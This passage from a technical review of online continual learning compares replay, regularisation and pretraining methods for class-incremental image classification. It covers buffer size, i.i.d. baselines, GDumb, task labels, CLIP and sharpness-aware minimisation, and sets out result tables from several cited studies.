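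LwF did better than EWC++, and on this benchmark it nearly matched ER with 1,000 stored images (7.6%). It beat ER with the same buffer size on Split MiniImageNet, which uses 100 ImageNet classes at 84×84 pixels. On CORe50, a larger dataset with 50 classes, it did slightly worse than sequential training.

In the 2021 survey, ER's errors came mostly from recency bias. At the end of the stream, the test set held 9,500 images of old classes. A-GEM assigned all of them to the five latest classes, ER assigned 5,852 and MIR assigned 5,330. MIR replays the images whose loss each new batch would increase, but it classified only about 20 more old images correctly than ER. Most of the reduction in images assigned to the latest classes was offset by more images assigned to the wrong old class.

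### Buffer size and where the accuracy goes

Replay improves steadily as the buffer grows. In the 2026 study, ER scored 9.0% with 100 stored images, 11.0% with 200, 14.5% with 500 and 17.6% with 1,000, so a tenfold larger buffer roughly doubled its accuracy. The 2023 evaluation covered larger buffers and also trained linear probes on the final features, using all the training data:

| | 500 stored | 2,000 stored | 8,000 stored |
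|---|---|---|---|
| GDumb | 8.8% | 18.5% | 39.6% |
| ER | 15.7% | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| ER-ACE | 20.8% | 29.9% | 35.1% |
| SCR, 118 images replayed per step | 13.2% | 28.3% | 43.5% |
| ER, 118 images replayed per step | – | – | 43.0% |
| i.i.d. reference | 28.3% | 35.3% | 39.0% |
| Linear probe on ER's features | 38.2% | 44.9% | 48.7% |
| Linear probe on the i.i.d. reference's features | 40.0% | 45.8% | 49.3% |

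With 2,000 stored images, ER was 7.1 points behind the i.i.d. reference, but a probe on its features was only 0.9 points behind. With 500, the gaps were 12.6 and 1.8 points. Most of what ER lost by seeing the classes in order was therefore in the head, and that loss was larger with the smaller buffer.

The 16.7-point difference between ER's accuracy and its probe's, with 2,000 images, is a poor measure of this loss because the probe trains on the whole dataset, which no online learner can do. The probe also beat the head of the i.i.d. reference by 10.5 points. The comparison doesn't show that every method leaves the backbone undamaged, since a probe on A-GEM's features reached only 18.7%.

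A probe score close to that of the i.i.d. reference does not mean that the features are good, because the reference is itself underfitted. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that cumulative forgetting was negative or close to zero for the methods they plotted, so the networks often got better at distinguishing early classes from one another as the stream went on. They attribute this to underfitting, since a network that has learned little from a task can still improve on it later. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) argues that random representations of raw pixels consistently beat the features that deep networks learn with online methods. If so, ER's features match the reference's partly because both networks learn so little in a single pass.

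ER-ACE's advantage over ER shrank as the buffer grew, from 5.1 points with 500 images to 1.7 with 2,000 and 0.2 with 8,000. The 2026 study, which used half as many tasks and a third as many steps, found a gain of 5.2 points with 500 images. Stopping new images from suppressing old classes seems to matter most when replay has too few old images to undo the effect.

### Why the i.i.d. reference is not an upper bound

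In the 2026 study, ER with 1,000 stored images scored 17.6% and the i.i.d. reference scored 17.3%, a difference well within the uncertainty of about 0.9 points on each score. However, ER-ACE and DLER beat the reference by 6 and 8 points. It seems odd that a learner could do better when classes arrive in sequence than when they are shuffled.

ER can score higher than the reference because it does more training. The reference trains on each of the 50,000 images once, in 5,000 steps of ten images. It evidently has no replay buffer, since its score stays the same whatever the size of the other methods' buffers. ER also takes 5,000 steps, but each adds ten replayed images, so it processes 100,000 images in total. For a network that underfits badly in one pass, this extra training can outweigh the harm from the order of the data.

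Lin and colleagues also report a stronger reference from Caccia and colleagues, called IID++, which scored 23.5%, slightly below DLER's 25.1%. On Split MiniImageNet with 2,000 stored images, DLER scored 25.6%, ER-ACE 24.8% and IID++ 20.7%. Replay methods don't always beat the reference, however. On Split TinyImageNet, ER scored 12.7% even with 4,000 stored images, below the plain reference's 17.3%.

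The 2023 evaluation uses a better reference, an i.i.d. learner trained with the same procedure as ER. Both have the same buffer and take three steps per batch, and only the order of the stream differs. The reference's score therefore rises with buffer size, and ER scored below it at all three sizes. However, the reference is an upper limit only for methods with the same computing budget. With 8,000 stored images, ER scored 43.0% when it replayed 118 images per step, 4 points above the reference, but it processed 384 images for every ten that arrived, while the reference processed 60. A fair limit for that version of ER would be a shuffled run that also replays 118 images per step, which the evaluation doesn't include.

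The gap between the i.i.d. reference and an online method measures the performance lost by seeing data sequentially only if both use the same buffer and take the same number of gradient steps on the same number of images.

### GDumb and the value of the buffer alone

GDumb (Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner) trains only on its buffer, so it shows how much of a score the stored images could produce by themselves. According to *FETCH* (2024), it keeps the stored classes balanced by removing images from the largest class when a new class needs room, and it starts each training run from scratch.

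In the 2021 survey, GDumb beat ER on Split CIFAR-100 at every buffer size, with accuracies of 10.4% against 7.6% for 1,000 images, 22.1% against 17.0% for 5,000, and 28.8% against 18.4% for 10,000. GDumb trains only on the images in its buffer, while ER also trains on the rest of the stream. Mai and colleagues wrote that this result raised concerns about progress in the field. A method can score well because its buffer is large, even if it learned little from the rest of the stream.

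But GDumb's lead also comes from how much it trains. A learner that replays ten images per step makes little use of a buffer of 10,000, since it replays each slot only about five times in a single pass over Split CIFAR-100. Mai and colleagues tested what they call the review trick, in which a replay method also trains on its buffer after each task, with a learning rate ten times smaller. With 10,000 stored images, this raised ER's accuracy from 18.4% to 32.0% and MIR's from 19.3% to 35.2%, both above GDumb. Classifying by class means, without any extra training, raised ER to 31.0%.

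The 2023 evaluation shows the same dependence. ER beat GDumb by 6.9 points with 500 stored images and by 9.7 with 2,000, so it learned from images it could not keep. With 8,000 images, 16% of the training set, ER was 4.7 points behind, but replaying 118 images per step instead of ten put it 3.4 points ahead. Over the whole stream, ER replayed from each slot in that buffer about 18 times at ten images per step and about 200 times at 118.

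GDumb's score also depends on the share of the data that fits in the buffer. CORe50 has about 2,400 training images per class, so a buffer of 1,000 images holds less than 1% of the training set. With that buffer, GDumb scored 15.1%, ER 23.5% and MIR 27.0%. With a buffer of 10,000 images, GDumb scored 32.6%, above ER but still below MIR.

Studies differ on how useful GDumb is during the stream. Mai and colleagues found that it had the highest accuracy at every test along the Split CIFAR-100 stream with 5,000 stored images, whereas Caccia and colleagues counted its accuracy as zero until the end. The results differ because Mai and colleagues retrained GDumb from scratch for each test, which gave it the second-longest running time of the methods they compared. Testing after every batch would make the running time prohibitive.

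### What changes when the learner has task labels

The early single-pass studies tested networks with task labels on 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each. The scores below come from the GEM paper (2017) by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, and from the A-GEM paper (2018) and a 2019 study of tiny buffers, both by Chaudhry and colleagues. The two Chaudhry papers measured accuracy on 17 of the 20 tasks.

| | GEM paper | A-GEM paper | Tiny-buffer study |
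|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images per class | 51 | 13 | 13 |
| Sequential training | 46.3% | 42.9% | 40.6% |
| EWC | 49.8% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| SI | – | 47.1% | – |
| iCaRL | 54.6% | 50.1% | – |
| GEM | 67.8% | 61.2% | – |
| A-GEM | – | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| ER, reservoir sampling | – | – | 68.5% |
| All tasks' data together | – | 68.3% | 68.3% |

Small differences between scores in the GEM paper mean little. In its separate comparison of buffer sizes, GEM scored 65.4% and iCaRL 50.8% when each stored 5,120 images. GEM depends heavily on its buffer, and with 200 images, or two per class, it scored 48.7%, below EWC.

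A-GEM is much more accurate with task labels. After one pass over a 20-task Split CIFAR-100, it reached 62.3% accuracy with task labels and about 1,300 stored images, but 3.6% in the 2021 survey with no task labels and 5,000 stored images. Its constraint protects what the network needs to tell the classes of an old task apart, but apparently does little to keep the logits of old and new classes comparable.

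Task labels did not bring weight penalties close to replay in these single-pass tests, even though labels remove the suppression of old classes and the need to compare classes from different tasks. EWC was within a point of sequential training in two of the three studies, and ER beat EWC by 27 points in the tiny-buffer study. Without labels, ER with 1,000 stored images led EWC++ by only 4 points in the 2021 survey, because both did badly.

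When task labels are available, weight penalties fail for a different reason. The A-GEM paper argues that a network that hasn't converged gives poor estimates of which weights matter, and each task in this stream lasts only 250 steps. The results on Permuted MNIST support this, since each task there lasts about 5,500 steps, still in a single pass, and EWC scored 68.3% against 47.9% for sequential training. RWalk, another weight penalty, reached 85.7%, not far behind A-GEM's 89.1%. On CIFAR-100, Chaudhry and colleagues also varied the number of passes from 1 to 30. More passes improved EWC's accuracy significantly only with a full-size ResNet-18 in place of the reduced one.

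Part of the advantage that regularisers show in multi-epoch studies comes from a weaker baseline. On the rotated MNIST digits, where extra passes made sequential training worse, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also measured the average accuracy of EWC and GEM:

| Passes per task | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 53% | 49% | 43% |
| EWC | 55% | 59% | 61% |
| GEM | 86% | 88% | 89% |

EWC's lead over sequential training grew from 2 points to 18, but 10 of the 16 extra points came from sequential training getting worse and only 6 from EWC getting better.

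Separate networks for each task also compare less well with a shared network when training is limited to a single pass. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each CIFAR-100 task its own small network, the networks forgot nothing, but their average accuracy was 42.4%, lower than with sequential training. In the offline experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, separate networks did slightly better than EWC and SI. A small network that sees only 2,500 images once learns too little, while a shared network can build on features from earlier tasks.

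### Both test conditions in one multi-epoch study

Buzzega and colleagues reported both test conditions on Split CIFAR-10, with 50 passes over each of five tasks. The replay methods stored 200 images, or 20 per class:

| Method | Class-incremental | Task-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 19.6% | 61.0% |
| Online EWC | 19.5% | 68.3% |
| SI | 19.5% | 68.1% |
| LwF | 19.6% | 63.3% |
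| A-GEM | 20.0% | 83.9% |
| ER | 44.8% | 91.2% |
| DER++ | 64.9% | 91.9% |
| Joint training | 92.2% | 98.3% |

Task labels narrowed the gap between online EWC and DER++ from 45 points to 24, but the gap between online EWC and ER only from 25 points to 23. Labels make the test easier for every method, so it is fairer to compare how much of the distance between sequential and joint training each method recovers. By this measure, labels helped ER more than online EWC. ER went from recovering about a third of the distance to about four fifths, while online EWC went from none to about a fifth.

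Regularisers did much better in other offline tests with task labels. In van de Ven and colleagues' Split CIFAR-100 test, EWC came within 3 points of joint training, leaving replay little room to improve on it, but they used frozen pretrained layers and tuned λ on the test data. In Buzzega and colleagues' experiment, the network learned all its features from random weights, and the penalty had to protect every layer. The gap between regularisers and replay therefore closes when the learner has task labels, many passes, a well-chosen λ and features that don't need protecting. A learner that makes a single pass from random weights has at most the task labels.

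### Why published rankings disagree

Reported scores for ER vary widely on what looks like the same benchmark. With 1,000 stored images, one pass over CIFAR-100 and one step per batch, ER scored 7.6% in the 2021 survey and 17.6% in the 2026 study. The survey used 20 tasks and no augmentation, while the 2026 study used ten tasks and augmentation. The SCR paper, which also used ten tasks, reported 11.2%. A new method that scored 15% would therefore beat the ER baselines in the survey and the SCR paper but not the one in the 2026 study.

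The computing budget can matter more than the method. Split TinyImageNet offers an unusually close comparison, because the 2023 and 2026 studies both used 20 tasks of ten classes, 4,000 stored images and a reduced ResNet-18:

| Method | One step per batch (2026) | Nine steps per batch (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 12.7% | 21.2% |
| ER-ACE | 17.9% | 23.6% |
| DER++ | 10.8% | 22.9% |
| SCR | 10.2% | 16.9% |
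| DLER | 20.3% | – |
| i.i.d. reference | 17.3% | 26.5% |

Plain ER with nine steps per batch scored higher than DLER with one. ER-ACE's lead over ER shrank from 5.2 points with one step to 2.4 with nine, and DER++ scored below ER with one step but above it with nine. Tuning and augmentation also differed between the studies, so the extra steps may not explain all of these differences. Still, a ranking based on one step per batch may not hold for a learner with time for more.

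Extra steps are most useful with a large buffer. In the 2021 survey, taking several steps on each incoming batch raised ER's score by 1 point with 1,000 stored images, by 2.7 with 5,000 and by 8 with 10,000. The same is true of larger replay batches. With 8,000 stored images in the 2023 evaluation, the six methods other than A-GEM that trained on ten replayed images per step scored between 31.8% and 36.9%. Raising ER's replay batch to 118 added 8.1 points, more than the spread between those methods. It also brought ER level with SCR, so SCR's lead at that buffer size probably came from its larger replay batch and not from its contrastive loss.

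Many of the remaining differences are no larger than the noise. In the 2023 evaluation with 2,000 stored images, seven replay methods scored between 28.2% and 30.4% on Split CIFAR-100, with standard deviations of up to 1.9 points over five runs. A simple combination of ER and LwF scored highest. The choice of method still mattered with 500 images, where the spread was 7.6 points and ER-ACE was clearly ahead of ER. SCR scored lowest of the seven with 500 images and highest with 8,000, so a comparison at a single buffer size can miss how the ranking changes.

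Choices that papers rarely mention in their titles or abstracts can also affect scores. One is how a method uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the mean and variance of the current batch. New and stored images can pass through the network together and share these statistics, or pass through separately and use their own. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that the better option differed between methods, and generally used whichever worked best for each.

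The studies also tuned their methods differently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato ran a grid search for each method and reported its best results. Mai and colleagues adopted the A-GEM paper's protocol, which allows repeated passes over a few tuning tasks. The 2023 evaluation was stricter and ran 200 trials per method on the first four tasks of the stream, learning them online. Lin and colleagues chose DLER's two main settings on a random 10% of the training data. That sample would normally include images from every task, which an online learner would not have when choosing its settings.

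Even careful tuning on early tasks can mislead. When Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tried to choose the replay batch size this way, the search always picked a large one. After four tasks, a buffer of 2,000 images holds a fifth of the roughly 10,000 seen so far, so training mostly on the buffer works well. By the end of the stream, the same buffer holds only 4% of the images seen. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues instead fixed the batch size at ten for every method except SCR, although their test with 8,000 images showed how much the batch size matters.

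## Fine-tuning a pretrained network on the stream

Pretraining gives a network general features, such as edges, textures and shapes, that it has little time to learn in a single pass over the stream. The network first trains for many passes on a large image dataset, usually ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The online learner then starts from these weights with a new head. In fine-tuning, the learner updates both the backbone and the head as the stream arrives.

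Pretraining could raise accuracy because better features let the network learn each task to a higher level. It could also reduce forgetting, because a network that starts close to a good solution may need to change its weights less. In the quadratic approximation used earlier, halving the distance the weights move cuts the increase in an old task's loss to a quarter, if the curvature stays the same. Either effect can raise accuracy at the end of a stream, so a higher final accuracy doesn't show whether the network forgot less.

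### What better features are worth in one pass

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia*, measured the first effect alone. They shuffled all the classes into one stream, so that no task could overwrite another, and averaged each network's accuracy over a single pass. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Random weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.2% | 53.4% |
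| ResNet-50 | 14.0% | 56.7% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 9.8% | 57.6% |
| Vision transformer, small | 7.0% | 76.9% |

The stream had no tasks, so the gains of 37 to 70 points did not come from reduced forgetting across tasks. Pretraining also reversed the effect of model size. The small transformer did worse than the tiny one when both started from random weights, but far better with pretrained weights.

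### Eleven methods from two starting points

Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?*, returned to a sequence of tasks. They ran 11 methods on class-incremental streams of 20 tasks, in a single pass with batches of ten. They trained each method both from random weights and from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The replay methods stored 1,000 images. The table gives final accuracy and forgetting on Split CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. Forgetting is a task's accuracy just after training on it minus its final accuracy.

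| Method | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, pretrained | Gain | Forgetting, random | Forgetting, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 14.3% | 56.6% | 42.4 | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| GDumb | 9.8% | 46.8% | 37.0 | 13.6 | 19.6 |
| ER | 9.1% | 43.7% | 34.6 | 52.1 | 50.2 |
| MIR | 8.0% | 42.0% | 34.0 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| DER++ | 15.7% | 44.4% | 28.7 | – | – |
| SCR | 25.8% | 51.9% | 26.1 | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| GSS | 6.9% | 25.6% | 18.7 | 50.7 | 66.9 |
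| LwF | 8.4% | 23.4% | 15.0 | 8.8 | −2.1 |
| EWC++ | 1.0% | 5.4% | 4.4 | 2.2 | 89.4 |
| A-GEM | 3.0% | 4.7% | 1.7 | 59.2 | 90.1 |

Pretraining raised accuracy for every method, but it clearly reduced forgetting only for LwF and hardly changed it for ER. Adding ER's forgetting to its final accuracy gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on a task just after training, about 60% from random weights and over 90% from pretrained ones. Both networks then lost about 50 points, which was more than four fifths of what the randomly initialised network had learned and about half of what the pretrained one had. By that measure, pretraining helped ER retain more.

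The jump for EWC++ occurs because the network trained from random weights had learned nothing it could forget. Its accuracy of 1.0% is what guessing among 100 classes would give. The pretrained network learned each task well and then forgot it. Its final accuracy of 5.4% is close to the 5% that a network scores by assigning every image to the last five classes, and A-GEM's final accuracy is also close to 5%. Pretrained features evidently did not stop new images from suppressing the old classes in the head.

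The pretrained and randomly initialised networks differed in more than their weights. The randomly initialised network was the reduced ResNet-18, with fewer channels and a smaller first filter, and it was trained on CIFAR images at their original 32×32 pixels. For the pretrained network, Lee and colleagues enlarged the images to 224×224 pixels, 49 times as many, and lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that width alone has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting, although the CIFAR-10 experiments by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu had found hardly any effect. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), longer training removes the benefit of a larger network, so width may matter more in a short stream than in multi-epoch training.

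Two comparisons suggest that pretraining still accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The ResNet-18 in the shuffled stream gained 37 points from a change of weights alone, about as much as ER gained here. On the bird dataset Split CUB-200, which has about 30 training images per species, Lee and colleagues used 224-pixel images for both starting points, and ER's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 21.1% with pretraining. Pretraining does not always help. In *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025), a method that learns new classes without labels did slightly worse with ImageNet weights on datasets of cars, aircraft and pets, perhaps because the pretrained features were too general to separate such similar classes.

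### Which methods gain most

Lee and colleagues conclude that methods which regularise less gain more from pretraining. ER, which adds no penalty to the ordinary loss, gained 34.6 points on Split CIFAR-100, while EWC++ and LwF gained 4.4 and 15.0.

The largest gain, however, belongs to iCaRL, which does regularise. It adds a penalty on changes in the network's outputs, like LwF's. It gained more than ER on all three datasets in the main comparison:

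| Gain in accuracy | ER | GDumb | SCR | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 26.1 | 42.4 |
| Split CUB-200 | 19.8 | 34.1 | 37.4 | 38.1 |
| Split MiniImageNet | 48.4 | 33.0 | 34.1 | 60.8 |

(MiniImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the pretrained network had already seen its classes. Lee and colleagues chose it deliberately as an extreme case.)

The type of classifier explains these figures better than the amount of regularisation does. iCaRL and SCR classify by class means, and GDumb trains its head only on a class-balanced buffer, so the stream of new images cannot bias a classification head in any of the three. On CUB-200 all three gained far more than ER. The buffer was also unusually valuable there, because its 1,000 images are 18% of the training set. EWC++ and A-GEM gained least because their heads collapsed onto the latest task. Lee and colleagues did not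 include sequential training, which has no regularisation and normally collapses in the same way on a shared head.

Pretraining changed the ranking as well as the scores. From random weights SCR led iCaRL by 11.5 points on Split CIFAR-100, and from pretrained weights iCaRL led SCR by 4.7. Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal with a tiny vision transformer, 500 stored images and a single pass over 20 tasks of CIFAR-100. They let each method use its buffer only once every 100 steps, and about 10% of the data overlapped at the task boundaries. For comparison they quote the scores of randomly initialised networks from an earlier study, which had its own settings:

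| Method | Random weights (earlier study) | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 5.8% | 68.2% |
| ER | 8.7% | 73.5% |
| DER++ | 16.0% | 67.8% |
| SCR | 19.3% | 69.9% |
| OnPro | 22.7% | 69.4% |

OnPro, a replay method that represents each class by a prototype, beat ER by 14 points when training started from random weights but trailed it by 4 when it started from pretrained weights. A-GEM scored 68.2%, compared with 4.7% in the study by Lee and colleagues, so it does not always collapse on pretrained networks. The two studies used different transformers and optimisers, and their tasks overlapped to different degrees. Any of these differences could have weakened the bias towards new classes.

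Smaller refinements can also lose their effect with a pretrained network. *Beyond Class Marginals* (Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye, 2026) changes only the order in which a learner replays its stored classes. With 200 classes in the buffer and eight replayed images per step, independent random draws leave an average of 25 steps between two appearances of a class, but the longest gap in 3,000 steps was 263. The paper's scheduler replays every stored class once, in shuffled order, before repeating any, which keeps the same average but caps the gap at 49. In single-pass class-incremental tests from random weights, it raised ER-ACE's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points. With a pretrained transformer, it helped on streams with unequal class sizes when the replay batch was small, and made no material difference when the batch was larger.

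### Extra training on the buffer, and extra passes over the stream

If the head is the weak point, training it on balanced data should recover much of the loss. Lee and colleagues added a second stage after the stream ends, in which the learner makes 30 passes over its 1,000 stored images. At ten images per step, this adds 3,000 steps to the 5,000 taken on the stream.

| Method on Split CIFAR-100 | Network | After the stream | After the second stage |
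|---|---|---|---|
| ER | Random weights | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| ER | ResNet-18 | 43.7% | 58.6% |
| ER | ResNet-50 | 50.8% | 65.4% |
| A-GEM | ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 58.0% |
| A-GEM | ResNet-50 | 4.5% | 62.8% |
| iCaRL | ResNet-18 | 56.6% | 58.7% |
| SCR | ResNet-18 | 51.9% | 49.6% |

A-GEM finished within 3 points of ER, although it was useless as a classifier when the stream ended. Its gradient constraint therefore did not stop the backbone from becoming or staying useful, which is further evidence against ranking methods by how much they regularise. The methods that already used class means gained little or lost accuracy. GDumb reached 57.4% with the ResNet-50, so the 1,000 stored images and pretrained weights were enough to reach most of ER's 65.4%, and ER's training on the stream added about 8 points.

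In another test, Lee and colleagues discarded the head after each task and trained a new one on the buffer. Forgetting was 29.1 points. With the head that ER had trained on the stream, it was 50.2 for the ResNet-18 and 42.9 for the ResNet-50, and the paper is inconsistent about which of these to compare with the 29.1. Either way, a large part of the forgetting was in the head.

The second stage has a drawback in an online setting, because the 65.4% result is available only after the stream ends. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many real streams never end, and that a buffer may be too small to represent all the classes in a longer stream.

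They also compared a single pass with five passes over each task:

| Starting weights | ER, one pass | ER, five passes | LwF, one pass | LwF, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.1% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 43.7% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 19.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.9% | 44.2% | 26.0% | 17.8% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 52.8% | 55.4% | 37.7% | 35.5% |

With ImageNet weights, the four extra passes lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. ER's forgetting rose from 50.2 to 59.1 with the ResNet-18 and from 42.9 to 51.0 with the ResNet-50. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the current task. A pretrained network has already learned most of what it needs after one pass, and further passes mainly make it forget the old classes as it trains on the new ones. Training for a single pass, which badly hurts a randomly initialised network, can therefore help a pretrained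 one.

### Labels, captions or no supervision

CLIP, in the last row of that table, is a network trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. It can classify images without any further training by matching them to the names of the classes. Lee and colleagues compared CLIP's ResNet-50 with one trained on ImageNet labels, using ER in a single pass:

| Dataset | Training images per class | ImageNet weights | CLIP weights |
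|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 500 | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| Split CUB-200 | about 30 | 48.1% | 45.0% |
| Split QuickDraw (sketches) | 50 | 55.2% | 34.9% |
| Split FGVC-Aircraft | about 66 | 34.2% | 19.2% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives different CIFAR-100 scores, 50.8% and 52.3%, but CLIP still leads by 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that CLIP is better when images are scarce and ImageNet weights are better when they are plentiful. These four datasets show the opposite pattern, since CLIP led only on the one with the most images per class.

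The comparison wasn't quite even. CLIP's head started from the encoded names of all 100 classes, including those that had not yet arrived, while the ImageNet network's head started at random. CLIP also trained with a learning rate of 0.000001, against 0.01 for the other pretrained networks, and Lee and colleagues did not search extensively for good values. They think the low rate may explain why CLIP forgot less with ER (35.5 points against 42.9). Some combinations of method and network worked badly. For example, iCaRL reached 59.2% with ImageNet's ResNet-50 but 26.1% with CLIP's, with a standard deviation of 12 points over three runs.

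Wang and colleagues got a different ranking in their shuffled stream. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 averaged 79.3% with CLIP weights and 56.7% with ImageNet weights, and CLIP also did better on the other four datasets. Their metric and optimiser were different, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which weights are better, but Lee and colleagues' conclusion that ImageNet weights generally do better does not hold outside the setting they tested.

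Results for pretraining without labels or captions depend just as much on the setting. Lee and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images. SimCLR pulls together the features of altered copies of one image, SwAV uses one copy to predict which cluster another belongs to, and Barlow Twins makes the features of two copies correlate. With iCaRL, these networks reached 33.8%, 24.3% and 40.8% respectively, all far below the 59.2% of the network pretrained with labels. DER++ scored 15.6% with SimCLR weights, no better than from random weights. In the shuffled stream, transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images did slightly better on CIFAR-100 than those pretrained with labels, with the small transformer scoring 79.5% against 76.9%.

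The SimCLR results also show that less forgetting does not always mean higher accuracy. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the backbone with SimCLR's own loss and fitted the head to the buffer after each task, forgetting over five passes was 20.3 points, compared with 51.0 for ordinary fine-tuning of the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels. But accuracy was 34.7%, almost 10 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

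### What pretraining still leaves to confuse

Pretraining also changes the kind of mistake a network makes. Wang and colleagues trained a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, without replay or other protection against forgetting. It kept about 95% of its accuracy on cars until the fifth task, which introduced trucks, and then labelled nearly every car as a truck. A randomly initialised network would have assigned cars to whatever classes came next, similar or not.

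Classifying by class means with the same backbone did not remove the confusion. At that stage the classifier still recognised 97% of the cars but labelled 63% of the trucks as cars. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't forgetting in the usual sense, because features good enough to tell cars from aeroplanes may never have been good enough to tell cars from trucks. This is again the problem of missing comparisons between tasks, and pretraining reduces it only as far as the pretrained features already separate the classes.

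### Less forgetting when the task is known

Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, ran the cleanest test of how pretraining affects forgetting, because they changed only the initial weights. Before pretraining, they removed 267 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-100 classes, to keep the test classes out of the pretraining data. They then trained a ResNet-18 for five epochs on each of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks and gave it task labels at test time. Experience replay (ER) stored one image per class.

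| Method | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, pretrained | Forgetting, random | Forgetting, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 38.9% | 82.0% | 39.1 | 13.8 |
| EWC | 37.4% | 81.3% | 40.1 | 14.5 |
| A-GEM | 46.8% | 84.0% | 32.0 | 11.7 |
| ER | 48.6% | 84.4% | 29.8 | 11.4 |

Here pretraining reduced forgetting by about two thirds, even though the pretrained network started from higher accuracy. With sequential training, it scored 95.8% on each task just after learning it, compared with 78.0% for the network trained from random weights. In the same paper, a language model trained on pairs of question topics reached similar accuracy just after learning each task, 94.2% from random weights and 95.2% from pretrained ones. Pretraining still reduced its forgetting from 26.4 to 9.5 points.

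The method mattered much less than the starting weights. Pretraining shrank ER's lead over sequential training from 9.7 points to 2.4, and sequential training from pretrained weights beat every method trained from random weights. EWC gained 43.9 points from pretraining and ER gained 35.8, so the idea that less regularised methods gain more does not hold when task labels are available.

Pretraining cut ER's forgetting by 18 points in this study and by 2 in Lee and colleagues' study. The test condition probably explains much of the difference. Task labels remove the bias of a shared head, so the remaining forgetting comes from changes in the backbone, which good initial weights can limit.

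### Flat minima as an explanation

Mehta and colleagues explain the reduced forgetting with the flat-minimum account of Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues. They found that pretrained and randomly initialised networks moved a similar distance during later tasks, but the loss on the first task rose much less for the pretrained ones. Their measure of sharpness is the largest relative rise in the loss within a small region C around the weights w:

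$$\phi = 100 \cdot \frac{\max_{z \in C} L(w + Az) - L(w)}{1 + L(w)}$$

The matrix A restricts the search to 100 random directions because searching every direction would take too long. On Split CIFAR-100, average sharpness was 2.3 when training started from random weights and 0.1 when it started from pretrained weights.

If flatness is the cause, seeking it deliberately should help further. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

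$$\min_w \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This doubles the number of gradient computations. On Split CIFAR-100, without storing any images, SAM reduced the forgetting of sequential training from 39.1 to 28.5 points when training started with random weights, and from 13.8 to 8.6 points when it started with pretrained weights.

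The sharpness measurements fit the first result better than the second. SAM reduced sharpness on the two other image streams by about two thirds when training started from random weights. It left sharpness unchanged or raised it slightly when training started from pretrained weights, yet forgetting still fell. Sharpness also fails to predict which streams cause more forgetting. Mehta and colleagues trained on five unrelated datasets in turn, including handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers. The pretrained network's minima were as flat as on Split CIFAR-100, with a sharpness of 0.1, but sequential training forgot 38.3 points instead of 13.8. Measuring flatness in 100 random directions evidently misses the directions in which a very different task pushes the weights.

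*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that language models forget less in later fine-tuning if they were pretrained to find flat minima.

### Scale

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tested whether larger pretrained networks forget less. They pretrained transformers and ResNets on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in roughly 26,000 categories, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, split into two tasks with separate heads. Each task took 500 steps of 512 images, or about ten passes over its data. A vision transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first task while learning the second, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks with about 20 passes over each, the larger transformer lost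 an average of 1.8%.

Better networks also learn the first task better, so Ramasesh and colleagues controlled for first-task accuracy. They stopped fine-tuning the pretrained ResNets early, when their accuracy matched that of ResNets trained from random weights for about 300 passes. The pretrained networks still forgot far less. Larger pretrained networks forgot less than smaller ones, but networks trained from random weights forgot about as much whether they were small or large.

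The amount of pretraining data also mattered, but less than one might expect. A small transformer pretrained on a sixteenth of ImageNet-21k, roughly as many images as standard ImageNet, lost only about 3%. ResNets pretrained with SimCLR also resisted forgetting, so pretraining doesn't need labels to reduce forgetting when the task is known.

To explain it, the paper measures how much the features of different classes overlap, on a scale where 0 means that they are at right angles:

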